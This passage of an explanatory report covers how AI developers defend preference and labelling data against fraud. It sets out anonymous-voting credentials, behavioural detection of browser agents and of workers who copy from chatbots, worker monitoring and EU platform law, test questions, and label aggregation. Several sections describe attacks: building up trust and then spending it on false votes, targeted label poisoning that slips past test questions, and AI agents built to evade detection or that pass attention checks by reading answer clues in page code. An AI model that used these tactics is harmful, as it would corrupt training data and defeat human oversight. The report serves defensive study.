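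A visitor's allowance can grow with good behaviour. The Moderator can directly observe abuse such as flooding a site with requests, but a false vote looks like an honest one. An attacker could therefore vote sensibly for a while to build up an allowance, then spend it on false votes about a chosen subject.

The privacy protection also makes dishonest votes harder to remove from training data. When a developer discovers that an ordinary account has been voting dishonestly, it can delete everything that account submitted. If the votes came with unlinkable credentials and no login, the developer could stop the visitor from voting again but could not find the earlier votes to delete them.

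ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that criticised the announcement, called PACT a new version of the fight over WEI, because its backers had not yet decided who could become an issuer. If websites accepted only a few large companies as Anchors, those companies would control access much as device makers would have done under WEI. Mozilla acknowledges the danger. In its design each Moderator chooses its own Anchors, and a privacy-preserving calculation would show how much abuse came through each one, so that a site could judge a newcomer on its record.

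The work has since moved to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, under the name Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements, or MoLE. According to the architecture draft submitted in July, the privacy protections should hold even if participants collude. IETF's *MoLE Protocols* (2026), a companion draft by engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, sets out two protocols for proving an Endorsement and three for managing Credentials. The IETF has also opened a mailing list for the project, though not as part of a formal working group.

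*Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) reported at the end of July that websites could not yet use the system, and it does not appear to have launched since. In November, Cloudflare's *The post-quantum future of web privacy* (2026) examined the threat quantum computers pose to such protocols. For now, a developer that wants to limit anonymous voters has to rely on logins, phone numbers, CAPTCHAs and existing Privacy Pass tokens.

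## Detecting AI use from behaviour, and what monitoring costs workers

A label from an AI agent can be identical to a person's, and it can come through a real, verified worker's account. Some platforms therefore also examine how the worker produced each record. A script in the labelling page can log key presses, pasting, mouse movements and switches to other tabs, and check for signs that a program is operating the browser. Because the script runs in the worker's browser, the worker could disable it or falsify its results, but someone who only wants to save time may not bother.

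### What each signal can reveal

| Signal | Worker pastes a chatbot's answer | Worker retypes a chatbot's answer | AI agent does the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing rhythm | Too few keystrokes for the text | Usually looks normal | Often missing or far too fast |
| Pasting | Yes | No | Some agents paste |
| Leaving the tab | Yes, unless the chatbot is on another device | Yes, unless the chatbot is on another device | Usually not |
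| Mouse path | Looks normal | Looks normal | Often short and direct |
| Signs of automation in the browser | None | None | Often |
| The text itself | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

A worker who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and types it into the page passes nearly every behavioural check, because the keystrokes and mouse movements are human and the worker never leaves the tab. Copying may involve fewer pauses and corrections than composing, but that is weak evidence for dismissing someone. A worker who takes a preference label from a chatbot has nothing to retype, so the page records only an ordinary click after a plausible delay.

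The signals also have innocent explanations. Dictation software enters text without keystrokes, some people draft long answers in a word processor, and a careful worker may leave the tab to check a fact. Someone who can't use a mouse because of a disability may produce no mouse movements.

Pasting is stronger evidence of AI use when researchers also check whether the person's keystrokes could have produced the answer. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, researchers logged the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific in mid-2025 and flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of the answer. They then did this check by hand for each flagged person. About 9% had submitted text that seemed to come from an AI or from someone else. These people outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a check on answer quality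 would have favoured them.

### How browser agents differ from people

Agents are currently easier to recognise than people who copy from a chatbot, because most agents operate a page in ways no person would. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying in a forum. They ran seven agents on it, including products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, 1,000 times each, and had 56 students do the same tasks on their own computers.

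Three of the agents pasted text. Anthropic's Claude normally filled a whole field at once, and when told to type, it left less than a millisecond between keys. The agents that typed by default averaged under 10 milliseconds between keys. The students typed much more slowly and less regularly, and they often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. Agents also scrolled in sudden jumps, and some reached a button without any continuous mouse movement.

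Wang and colleagues trained one classifier on this behaviour and another on the browser's characteristics, such as its fonts and screen size. On a scale where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms, the behavioural classifier scored 0.999 and the browser classifier scored 0.82. Three of the agents ran in ordinary browsers on the researchers' own machines and looked the same. In a separate comparison, Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven agents, while the researchers' method caught all seven.

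The near-perfect score comes from testing the classifier on different runs by the same seven agents it was trained on. Other agents might behave differently, and Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may act more like people. One of the seven, the open-source agent Skyvern, may already be closer to human behaviour. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that Skyvern moved in a human-like way, while agents generally relied on the keyboard more than the mouse. Only two of the six agents in that comparison clicked a button that appeared when the mouse passed over a panel. A labelling site could hide a button in the same way, though this would also stop people who navigate by keyboard.

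*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) identified every real agent session in its data after treating agents as a separate class from people and older scripted bots. Its human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, so the thresholds may not suit a page where workers mostly read.

None of this shows how well detection works against someone trying to avoid it. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (November 2026) tests detectors against artificial typing and mouse movements designed to look human. In the October study of seven survey platforms, one agent's designer knew the tests, and the agent passed them every time. Platforms therefore have good reason to keep their detection methods secret, but secrecy makes it hard for workers to contest mistakes.

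### Answers left in the page's code

An agent can also pass a check because the page's code contains the answer. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a test survey with image questions and several attention checks. Three small text-only language models each took the survey 200 times. They passed the attention checks on both the text page and the image page in every run, although they couldn't see the pictures.

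The models could answer the image attention check because web developers normally attach a written description to each image and give its file a meaningful name. If the task is to pick which of two pictures contains a dog, and one file is called "dog", a program can answer without analysing either picture. When the researchers replaced the descriptions, file names and answer codes with meaningless ones, the models still reached the end of the survey but did little better than chance on the image check.

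The researchers then gave screenshots to three models that could process images. Two never completed the survey, with or without the changes. The third completed some runs and still passed the image attention check after the researchers removed the clues. All three were small enough to run on one desktop machine. Many commercial agents already work from screenshots, so hiding the clues probably does little against them.

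Removing image descriptions also makes pages harder for blind people to use, because their screen readers depend on them. A labelling project would benefit more from keeping the answers to test questions on the server and out of file names and button codes.

### Prolific's pilot test

Prolific offers researchers two checks for AI use. The first, released in May 2025, uses more than 15 kinds of behaviour, such as pasting and switching tabs, to look for people who answer written questions with a chatbot. The second, released in February 2026, looks for AI agents. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes how the company tested the agent check against six other methods in a single survey.

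Five agents took the survey 25 times each. Four were based on commercial products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, and Prolific's engineers built the fifth to avoid detection. All were told to behave like a person. To be confident that the human participants were real, Prolific chose people with the highest approval ratings in its own pool. According to Retraction Watch, the check flagged all 125 agent runs and none of the 124 human ones.

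| Method | Agent runs caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's agent check | 100% | 0% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Visual illusions that confuse AI models | 100% | 29% |
| Questions that people should be unable to answer | 47% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency between paired answers | 30% | 15% |

Mouse tracking distinguished AI agents from people because people averaged 85 movements per page, while most agents made six to ten. Gordon says the thresholds would probably need adjusting for each survey. A comparison page with two texts and two buttons gives a person less reason to move the mouse, so the difference could be smaller there.

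Gordon also recommends combining methods, but the share of people wrongly flagged depends on how a platform combines them. If mouse tracking and reCAPTCHA make their mistakes independently, flagging anyone who fails either would wrongly flag about 11% of people, while flagging only those who fail both would wrongly flag about 0.3% and still catch 90% of agents.

Prolific developed the agent check, ran the test and profits from the result. Westwood objects that outsiders can't examine the tool, which matters especially because Wang and colleagues found that the browser's characteristics are a weak signal. Prolific says its check looks for automated environments and non-human behaviour but hasn't published the details, so it may use better signals than those Wang and colleagues studied. Only an independent test could establish how well Prolific's signals work on unfamiliar agents.

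The 125 agent runs also cover only five agents, and the 25 runs of each are mostly repetitions. If the five agents were a random sample of all agent designs, catching all five would be compatible with missing as many as 45% of designs. They were not a random sample, and one was deliberately evasive, which makes the result more impressive. But Prolific's own engineers built that agent, and an outside attacker might have tried something they had not thought of.

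### How often a flag is wrong

Prolific tells customers that when its agent check flags someone, "it's correct 100% of the time based on our testing". But half the submissions in that test came from agents. Agents may be rare on a real platform, and if they are, even a small false positive rate can produce more false flags than true ones.

Seeing no false positives among 124 people is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 2.4%. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing none is (1 − q)^124, which falls to 5% when q is 2.4%.

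Suppose a developer receives 10,000 submissions, of which 1% come from agents, and the check catches every agent. It correctly flags 100 submissions. At a false positive rate of 2.4%, it also flags about 238 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only about 30% of the flags are then correct. In general, if a share p of submissions come from agents and the check catches a share s of those, the share of flags that are correct is

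ps / (ps + (1 − p)q).

| Submissions from agents | Correct flags if q is 2.4% | Correct flags if q is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 50% |
| 1% | 30% | 91% |
| 10% | 82% | 99% |

The false-positive rate could be far below 2.4%, and the pilot gives no evidence that it is that high. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, Prolific would need to test about 3,000 honest people without a single error. The test would also have to include people with unusual browsers, assistive software and slow connections, who may be underrepresented in a sample chosen for high approval ratings.

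Prolific's check for chatbot use had a false positive rate of 0.6% in the company's tests, and 98.7% of its flags were correct. For both figures to hold, roughly 30% or more of the test submissions must have involved AI. If only 5% did, at most about 90% of the flags would be correct with the same false positive rate.

A contractor who submits work for weeks is checked many times. If each honest submission had an independent 0.6% chance of a false flag, someone who made 200 submissions would have a 70% chance of at least one. A rule that dismissed people after a single flag would eventually remove most of the honest workforce. In practice, the same people would probably be falsely flagged repeatedly, such as those who dictate their answers. Requiring several flags before dismissal would therefore protect most workers but not these people.

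### Judging the text

AI-text detectors estimate whether a model wrote a passage, so they could in principle catch a worker who retypes an AI-written critique. Their results depend heavily on the threshold, as the 2023 estimates of AI use on MTurk showed.

OpenAI released a detector for AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. In OpenAI's tests, it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, if AI wrote one critique in ten, about a quarter of the detector's flags would be correct.

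AI-text detectors can wrongly flag non-native English writers more often than native speakers. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors attributed 61% of these essays to AI, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and more predictable phrases. Newer detectors may do better, but a labelling company with workers in many countries would still need to test a detector on writing those workers had done without AI before using its results against anyone.

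OpenAI's reviewers are banned from using detection software, which avoids this bias, but people who judge by style can make similar mistakes. Someone who learned formal English at school, or who likes dashes, may write in a way that a reviewer associates with chatbots. Workers can also disguise a chatbot's style. One contractor whom the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed had one chatbot help with a task, then asked another whether the text sounded like AI and, if it did, had it rewrite the text. Keystroke records are better evidence because a worker can dispute specific facts, such as whether they pasted a paragraph at a certain time.

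### Monitoring software and dismissal

To detect a worker using a chatbot in another window, a company has to monitor more than its own web page. Some companies require software that monitors the whole computer, which burdens every worker, including those who never cheat. *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), Dzieza's feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 people who produce AI training data. One of them, Katya, had to install monitoring software and pass a background check before starting work for Mercor.

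Another Mercor contractor, Chris, worked under a program called Insightful, which timed the work to the second and monitored everything on the computer. Dzieza reports that the company could dock contractors' pay for time the program marked as unproductive. If Chris stopped typing for a few minutes, a message appeared asking whether Chris had been working. Reading two long answers carefully takes very little typing, so tracking typing discourages the attention that a good preference label requires.

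Chris sometimes saw a colleague write on Slack that a difficult task had taken longer than allowed, and by the next day that person was gone from the project. Chris began switching the program off while reading instructions and working unpaid after the time limit, so the recorded times were too short. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects treat very fast work as a possible sign of AI use, so unpaid overtime could make an honest worker seem to be using AI.

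The pressure can also cause the behaviour the software is supposed to prevent. The contractor who had chatbots rewrite the text was a retail specialist whose time limit per task had fallen from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. The contractor switched Insightful off before opening ChatGPT and Copilot, so the monitoring record would have contained only a gap, like the one left by Chris's honest reading.

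Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* reports similar complaints of intrusive surveillance at Mercor. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes a survey of 160 American data workers, whose median wage was $15 an hour. More than half of those with an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the work accurately. A union and an advocacy group conducted the survey, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer, but its findings on time limits match what Dzieza heard.

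The companies have a serious case for monitoring. They told Dzieza that they need the software to record hours accurately and to stop people from using AI. Their customers are paying for human expertise, and staff at these companies described removing AI-written material as a constant struggle. Honest workers also benefit if customers trust the data enough to keep paying people for it. Prolific says it tries to be both effective and fair to participants, and it credits customers double their money for anyone its checks flag. That gives the company a financial reason not to flag people carelessly, though it could also discourage flagging doubtful cases.

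These arguments justify some monitoring, but not dismissal without an explanation. Each platform has a "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics", according to Dzieza, quoted in Longreads. A worker who doesn't know which measure led to their dismissal can't explain that they were using dictation software or that the recorder had failed. Workers also can't easily complain in public. Dzieza found that their contracts forbade them to describe their work in any detail, and most of those interviewed asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

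Companies could reduce the harm to workers without giving up detection. They could confine monitoring to the labelling page or to a laptop they supply, and treat a flag as a reason to examine someone's past work rather than as proof. They could also show an accused worker the evidence against them without publishing every detection threshold.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, deals with automated monitoring and dismissal. It covers paid work done in the EU through a digital platform, wherever the company is based, if the platform uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The work can be entirely online, so a California company that organises labelling by people in Italy would probably be covered. The directive doesn't cover users who rate a chatbot's replies without pay,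 or people outside the EU who label data.

The monitoring rules cover self-employed contractors as well as employees. Platforms may not use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while someone is neither working nor offering to work. Software that monitors a whole computer could easily break these rules if it captured a private message or kept running after work.

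The directive also prohibits identifying a worker by comparing their biometric data with a database of other people's. Typing rhythm can count as biometric data when it identifies someone, so a platform might break the law if it compared typing across all its accounts to find one person operating several. Checking whether a person or a program is typing is probably allowed, because it does not identify anyone.

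The platform must tell workers in writing, by their first working day, which kinds of data and activity it monitors and why. It must also explain the main factors in its automated decisions and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. This limits how much a platform can keep secret, though the directive does not explicitly require it to disclose exact thresholds.

In the EU, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. If an automated system made or supported the decision, the worker must receive written reasons by the day it takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation. OpenAI's reviewers must not explain what made them suspicious. A platform that did the same in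 the EU could struggle to meet these requirements whenever software had contributed to the suspicion.

The rights to reasons and review exclude "business users", which EU law defines as those who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary. Someone who labels data for an AI company is not selling to consumers, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. The directive requires the same protection for workers hired through a subcontractor, so platforms can't avoid it by hiring that way.

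Companies that monitor contractors in detail, for example by timing their work to the second, could also help those contractors prove that they were employees all along. The directive requires countries to presume that someone is an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, and it counts automated monitoring among the relevant facts.

Fines for breaking the monitoring and dismissal rules can reach the EU data-protection maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement may still be difficult. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers who stay on a platform for months while invitations from clients gradually stop, and questions whether workers and regulators will see such decisions clearly enough to challenge them. A labelling platform that suspected someone of using AI could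 likewise send them fewer tasks without closing their account.

EU countries had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, but only four did so on time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws by the day before the deadline (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*), and the fourth country appears to have been Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). About half of the other 23 were still debating legislation. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so in most of the EU a data worker who loses an account cannot yet rely on these new rights against the platform, although existing data-protection and employment law still applies.

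## Finding unreliable workers through test questions, agreement and payment

A developer can also judge workers by their answers alone. It can mix in test questions, show the same comparison to several people to see who agrees with whom, and set pay so that careful work earns more than guessing. Because these methods check the submitted labels, they may catch the effects of a malicious extension as well as those of a careless worker.

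### How many test questions it takes

Suppose a worker's queue contains ten test questions, each with two possible answers. Of the 1,024 possible sets of answers, one is entirely right and ten contain a single mistake, so someone who guesses has an 11/1,024 chance, or about 1%, of getting nine or more right. But a worker who picks the better response 90% of the time gets nine or more right only 74% of the time, so a pass mark of nine would fail about a quarter of these good workers. A pass mark of eight would pass 93% of them, along with 5.5% of guessers.

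A longer test makes both mistakes rarer. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 30, about one guesser in 900 passes and about one good worker in 700 fails. However, the developer learns nothing new about the responses from those 40 labels. *Benchmarking Soundtrack Recommendation Systems with SRBench* (2013) describes a project on Amazon Mechanical Turk that used one test question for every five ordinary ones. The project rejected workers who had answered at least 100 questions and got less than 65% of the test questions right. A guesser who had answered 20 test questions would still have avoided rejection about 13% of the time.

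Good test questions are harder to write for preference labels, because people can reasonably disagree about which response is better. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, require that a test question have a nearly certain answer and look like all the other questions. They suggest having a reward model score the whole dataset, keeping the pairs on which it is most confident, and asking experts to check those. They tried one reward model on six public datasets, and in most of them it agreed with the human label on more than 90% of its most confident pairs.

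They then tested the questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Some people received test questions chosen this way, and others received ordinary-looking comparisons with an added instruction such as "Please select the first option". In both groups, people who got every test question right did better on the rest of the work than those who missed any, but the gap was larger in the first group. An instruction to pick the first option is easy to spot, so a careless worker can obey it and go back to guessing.

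Choosing pairs on which a reward model is confident has drawbacks too. Another AI model will probably find them easy, so a worker who copies from a chatbot may pass. A reward model that learned from poisoned labels may also be confidently wrong about the subject under attack, and honest workers would then fail the test. These risks justify the expert check.

### One bad subject and leaked questions

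Test questions on other subjects won't catch a saboteur who answers dishonestly on only one. In the earlier example, the attacked subject made up 0.2% of the comparisons. If the developer draws 40 test questions at random from the same mix, the chance that any of them covers that subject is only 8%, and one wrong answer would not be enough to fail a worker. The developer would have to write extra questions about the subjects it most wants to protect, such as drug doses or elections, and guess which subjects an attacker will choose.

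Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding workers can identify test questions, even when a platform randomises them or generates them automatically, because any project has a limited supply. In their experiment, workers who knew which questions were probably tests spent more time on those but did not neglect the others, so the overall quality of the work rose. A saboteur could use the same knowledge to pass the tests while deliberately answering other questions badly.

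The usual remedy is to retire each test question before many people have seen it. If 1,000 workers each answer 40 test questions drawn evenly from a bank of 200, each question is seen by 200 people, while an ordinary comparison may be seen by only two or three. Retiring every question after five uses would require 8,000 questions, which would cost $16,000 at an illustrative $2 of expert time per question.

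Ordinary comparisons can replace some of the experts' work by supplying new test questions. If five workers who are each right 90% of the time judge the same pair independently, all five choose the better response 59% of the time and the worse one only once in 100,000 pairs. A pair on which all five agree can therefore become a test question. The developer can also compare each worker's scores on old and new questions. Someone who gets 95% of the old ones right but only 60% of the new ones has probably seen the old ones before.

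None of this works for ratings from ordinary users, whom the developer can hardly ask to rate somebody else's conversation.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

When several workers judge the same comparisons, the developer can estimate each worker's accuracy without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They designed it for patient records, which contain measurement errors and often lack a confirmed answer to check against. *DawidSkene*, from the software library of the labelling platform Toloka, presents the same model for crowd work.

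The model gives every worker w a table of error rates, in which e_w(k, c) is the probability that the worker answers k when the true answer is c. If p_c is the share of comparisons whose true answer is c, and worker w answered k_w, then

P(true answer is c) ∝ p_c × Π_w e_w(k_w, c).

The product runs over everyone who judged that comparison. The developer knows neither the true answers nor the error rates, so the method alternates between them. It usually starts by treating the majority vote as the truth. It then

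1. estimates each worker's error rates by counting how often they gave each answer, weighting every comparison by the current probability of each true answer;
2. puts those error rates into the formula above to get new probabilities for the true answers.

It repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure".

Suppose three workers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 judge a pair, and both answers are equally likely to be correct beforehand. The first worker says A and the other two say B. The formula gives A a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and B a weight of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A therefore has a probability of 0.144/0.180, or 80%, of being correct, although a majority vote would have chosen B. Six workers with an accuracy of 0.6 would have to say B to outweigh the first worker.

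It may seem strange that the accuracies can come from the answers alone. The information lies in how often pairs of workers agree. If two workers with accuracies q_1 and q_2 make independent mistakes, their agreement rate a satisfies

2a − 1 = (2q_1 − 1)(2q_2 − 1).

In the example, the best worker agrees with each of the other two 58% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. The left-hand sides are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so (2q_1 − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which gives q_1 = 0.9. The estimate needs a lot of data because it takes about 2,500 shared comparisons to tell 52% agreement from chance.

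The equation has a second solution, q_1 = 0.1, in which all three workers are usually wrong. Both solutions give the same agreement rates, so choosing between them requires assuming that most workers do better than chance. That assumption is false if most workers in a small pool have the answer-swapping extension.

When only one worker has the extension, the method corrects the labels automatically. It estimates that worker's accuracy at about 10%, so it counts each of their votes for B as strong evidence for A. It does much less against a worker who lies about one subject, because the standard model gives each worker the same error rates on every subject. Reversing two labels in a thousand lowers a worker's estimated accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

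### When several workers make the same mistake

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that workers' mistakes are independent of one another, given the true answer. Workers who consult the same chatbot break this assumption, and the studies of crowd work described earlier suggest that some will.

Suppose five workers are each right 70% of the time. Three paste the answer B from the same model, and the other two independently answer A. The three pasted votes contain only one judgement, so they count as one vote. One vote on each side then cancels, and the remaining vote gives A a 70% probability of being correct. Treating all five votes as independent would instead leave one vote for B and give B the 70% probability.

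The damage grows when the method also estimates the workers' accuracies. If the same five people judge a whole dataset, the three who paste the chatbot's answers always form the majority. The first step rates them as perfect and rates the two honest workers at 58%, which is how often someone who is right 70% of the time agrees with a chatbot of the same accuracy. The second step then treats the chatbot's answers as the truth, and further rounds change nothing. A developer who dismissed the two lowest-rated workers would dismiss the honest ones.

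Knowing the true accuracies would not fix this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs an example with three AI judges, two of which share much of their training data and tend to agree even when they are wrong. Assuming that the judges are independent leads to the opposite of the best label, even though the calculation uses each judge's correct error rates. The paper's alternative adds a term for every pair of judges that measures how strongly their answers depend on each other. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a paper on using language models to check company accounts, notes that well-known extensions of Dawid and Skene's model allow for difficult items and varying competence but still assume independence.

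Researchers studied collusion among crowd workers long before chatbots. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey, describes some researchers who add questions with known answers to expose colluders, and others who estimate the probability of collusion from workers' past work on the same tasks. Shared mistakes are the most useful sign of collusion. If two workers answer independently and are each right 90% of the time, both should be wrong on about one test question in a hundred. If they copy from the same source, and it is also right 90% of the time, both will be wrong on about ten.

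That clue is weaker for preference labels than for factual questions. People can independently make the same mistake when a false response is written confidently, and two people with similar tastes will agree against the majority without coordinating.

### When disagreement is not an error

Methods based on agreement treat the minority as mistaken. Suppose every worker is careful and consistent, but 70% prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. Length decides their choice in half of the comparisons, and everyone agrees in the other half. If the majority's choice is taken as correct, the workers who prefer long answers are wrong in the first half and right in the second, so their estimated accuracy is 50%. Dawid and Skene's method would give their votes no weight, just as if they had guessed.

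The developer can distinguish workers with firm minority tastes from guessers by showing each worker the same pair twice, some time apart. A guesser repeats the earlier choice half the time. A worker who is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, repeats it 82% of the time, and one with a firm minority taste repeats it nearly always. This test needs no answer key, but it cannot expose a saboteur, who may also answer consistently.

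Real workers are less consistent than this suggests. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for cases in which the same person had rated very similar items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, the scores differed by at least that much in 35.7% of 673 cases.

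One person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help defeating a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a paraphrase of that request.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which identical replies received different scores. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real preference and answered because the page required it. In 14 others, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot, with a different consideration coming to mind each time. They attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a real opinion that had not yet settled. The sample is small, and these classifications are judgements about why people answered as they did.

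Dropping inconsistent workers changes the result in a particular direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of workers rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out the inconsistent workers changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. A developer that dropped these workers as routine data cleaning would end up with a stricter model, perhaps without noticing that it had chosen one.

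It is unclear whether the stricter labels are better, because the consistent workers may have read more carefully or may just hold firmer views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also found that age, politics, personality and similar traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting different people. Inconsistency persisted among people who had passed attention checks.

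Consistent answers can also hide a misunderstanding. If one worker takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may answer consistently while judging a different quality. Better instructions would help, as would asking workers to explain some of their choices, but removing either worker would not.

For these reasons, a low agreement score alone is not a good reason to dismiss a worker. Repeating and rewording comparisons, even for a small part of the data, can show whether a worker is guessing or consistently disagrees with the others. The developer then has to decide how much weight to give workers who consistently disagree, which depends on whose preferences the model should serve.

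### Pass marks and pay

Many projects pay in full anyone who scores above a threshold and dismiss everyone else. Ipeirotis (2011) argued in a workshop talk that this gives good workers no reason to do better than the threshold and excludes decent workers who fall just short. He proposed basing pay on how many workers of a given quality are needed to reach the accuracy the buyer wants. A majority vote among nine independent workers who are each right 70% of the time is right about 90% of the time. On this principle, each of the nine would earn a ninth of what one worker with 90% accuracy earns, which may be a fair price for the information but is too little for most people to live on.

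Liu and colleagues analysed a common compromise, in which everyone gets a base wage and those who pass the test questions get a bonus. If a worker's effort never changed, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially as the number of test questions grew. But a worker who knows that a long test is accurate can ease off until they are just above the pass mark, where the outcome remains uncertain.

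Liu and colleagues compared this arrangement with an ideal one in which the company could choose the worker's effort directly. With n test questions, the company's loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the loss by a factor of about 2.4, far less than the exponential formula would give. The proof assumes a worker who dislikes risk and responds precisely to the incentives, but few real workers calculate that precisely.

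### Paying workers for predicting each other

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, rewards honest work without test questions. The organiser uses one worker's answer to predict a second worker's answer to the same comparison, and pays the first worker according to how accurate the prediction was.

Suppose two workers are each right 90% of the time and the better response is equally likely to be A or B. If the first worker prefers A, the second will also prefer A with probability 0.82. The organiser has to know this figure in advance. It scores the first worker by the logarithm of the probability that their answer implied for what the second worker then said, and adds a constant to keep the payment positive. With an honest partner, an honest worker scores on average

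0.82 ln 0.82 + 0.18 ln 0.18 = −0.47,

while a worker who reverses every answer scores −1.44. Honesty is therefore the better policy as long as the other worker is honest too.

The two workers could score even higher by always answering A without reading anything. Every prediction would then come true, and each would score ln 0.82, or −0.20. Neither could gain by changing strategy alone, so the arrangement is stable, and game theorists call it an uninformative equilibrium. The organiser would pay more for these worthless labels than for honest ones.

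Dasgupta and Ghosh removed that temptation in 2013 for workers who answer many similar questions with two possible answers. With their method, the organiser also does not need to know the agreement rate in advance. Two workers earn a point if they agree on the same question and lose a point if their answers to two different questions match. Workers who judge the responses agree more often on the same question than on different ones, while those who always give the same answer agree equally often on both.

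| What the two workers do | Agree on the same question | Agree on different questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge honestly and are right 90% of the time | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Both always answer A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both guess | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One is honest and the other reverses every answer | 18% | 50% | −0.32 |
| Both copy the same chatbot | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Two workers who both reversed every answer would also earn 0.32, no more than they would earn by answering honestly. The serious problem is in the last row, where copying a chatbot pays better than doing the work. Like Dawid and Skene's method, this one fails when workers take their answers from the same source.

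### Subtracting what the chatbot knows

In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), the developer also has a chatbot label the questions. The developer then applies the same score separately to the questions the chatbot labeled A and those it labeled B. Two workers who copy that chatbot both answer A to every question in the first group. They therefore agree as often on different questions as on the same question, so their score falls to zero.

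Honest workers still earn something, because their answers contain information that the chatbot's do not. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent of people's, then within a group, the answers of two honest workers from the earlier example match 82% of the time on shared questions and 55% of the time on different questions. Their score is the difference, 0.27.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues took 10,461 comparisons of AI answers that Prolific workers had judged and replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Up to a fifth copied GPT-4, up to a fifth answered at random, and up to a fifth nearly always gave the most common answer. The researchers then measured how often each method scored a randomly chosen original worker above a randomly chosen cheater, with 0.5 expected by chance.

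| Method | Average result | Result in a bad crowd (a tenth of the simulated crowds did this badly or worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting agreements | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid and Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Agreement on same questions minus different ones | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| The same, within groups set by the developer's chatbot | 0.85 | 0.77 |

In the bad crowds, the first three methods rated cheaters above honest workers more often than not. Zhang and colleagues' method was more reliable there, though Dawid and Skene's often did better when none of the cheaters used a chatbot. The gap was much smaller on three sets of labels for hateful, offensive or toxic comments, where Dawid and Skene's method scored between 0.81 and 0.89 and Zhang and colleagues' scored between 0.85 and 0.94.

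The developer needs a chatbot's answers to only some of the questions. Answers to half were enough to beat the ordinary version of the score in nearly every case, and a fifth could be enough where people and the chatbot differed clearly. The developer does have to use the same model as the cheaters, because much of the copied agreement remained when the models were different. Even two separate runs of the same model stayed somewhat correlated after the adjustment.

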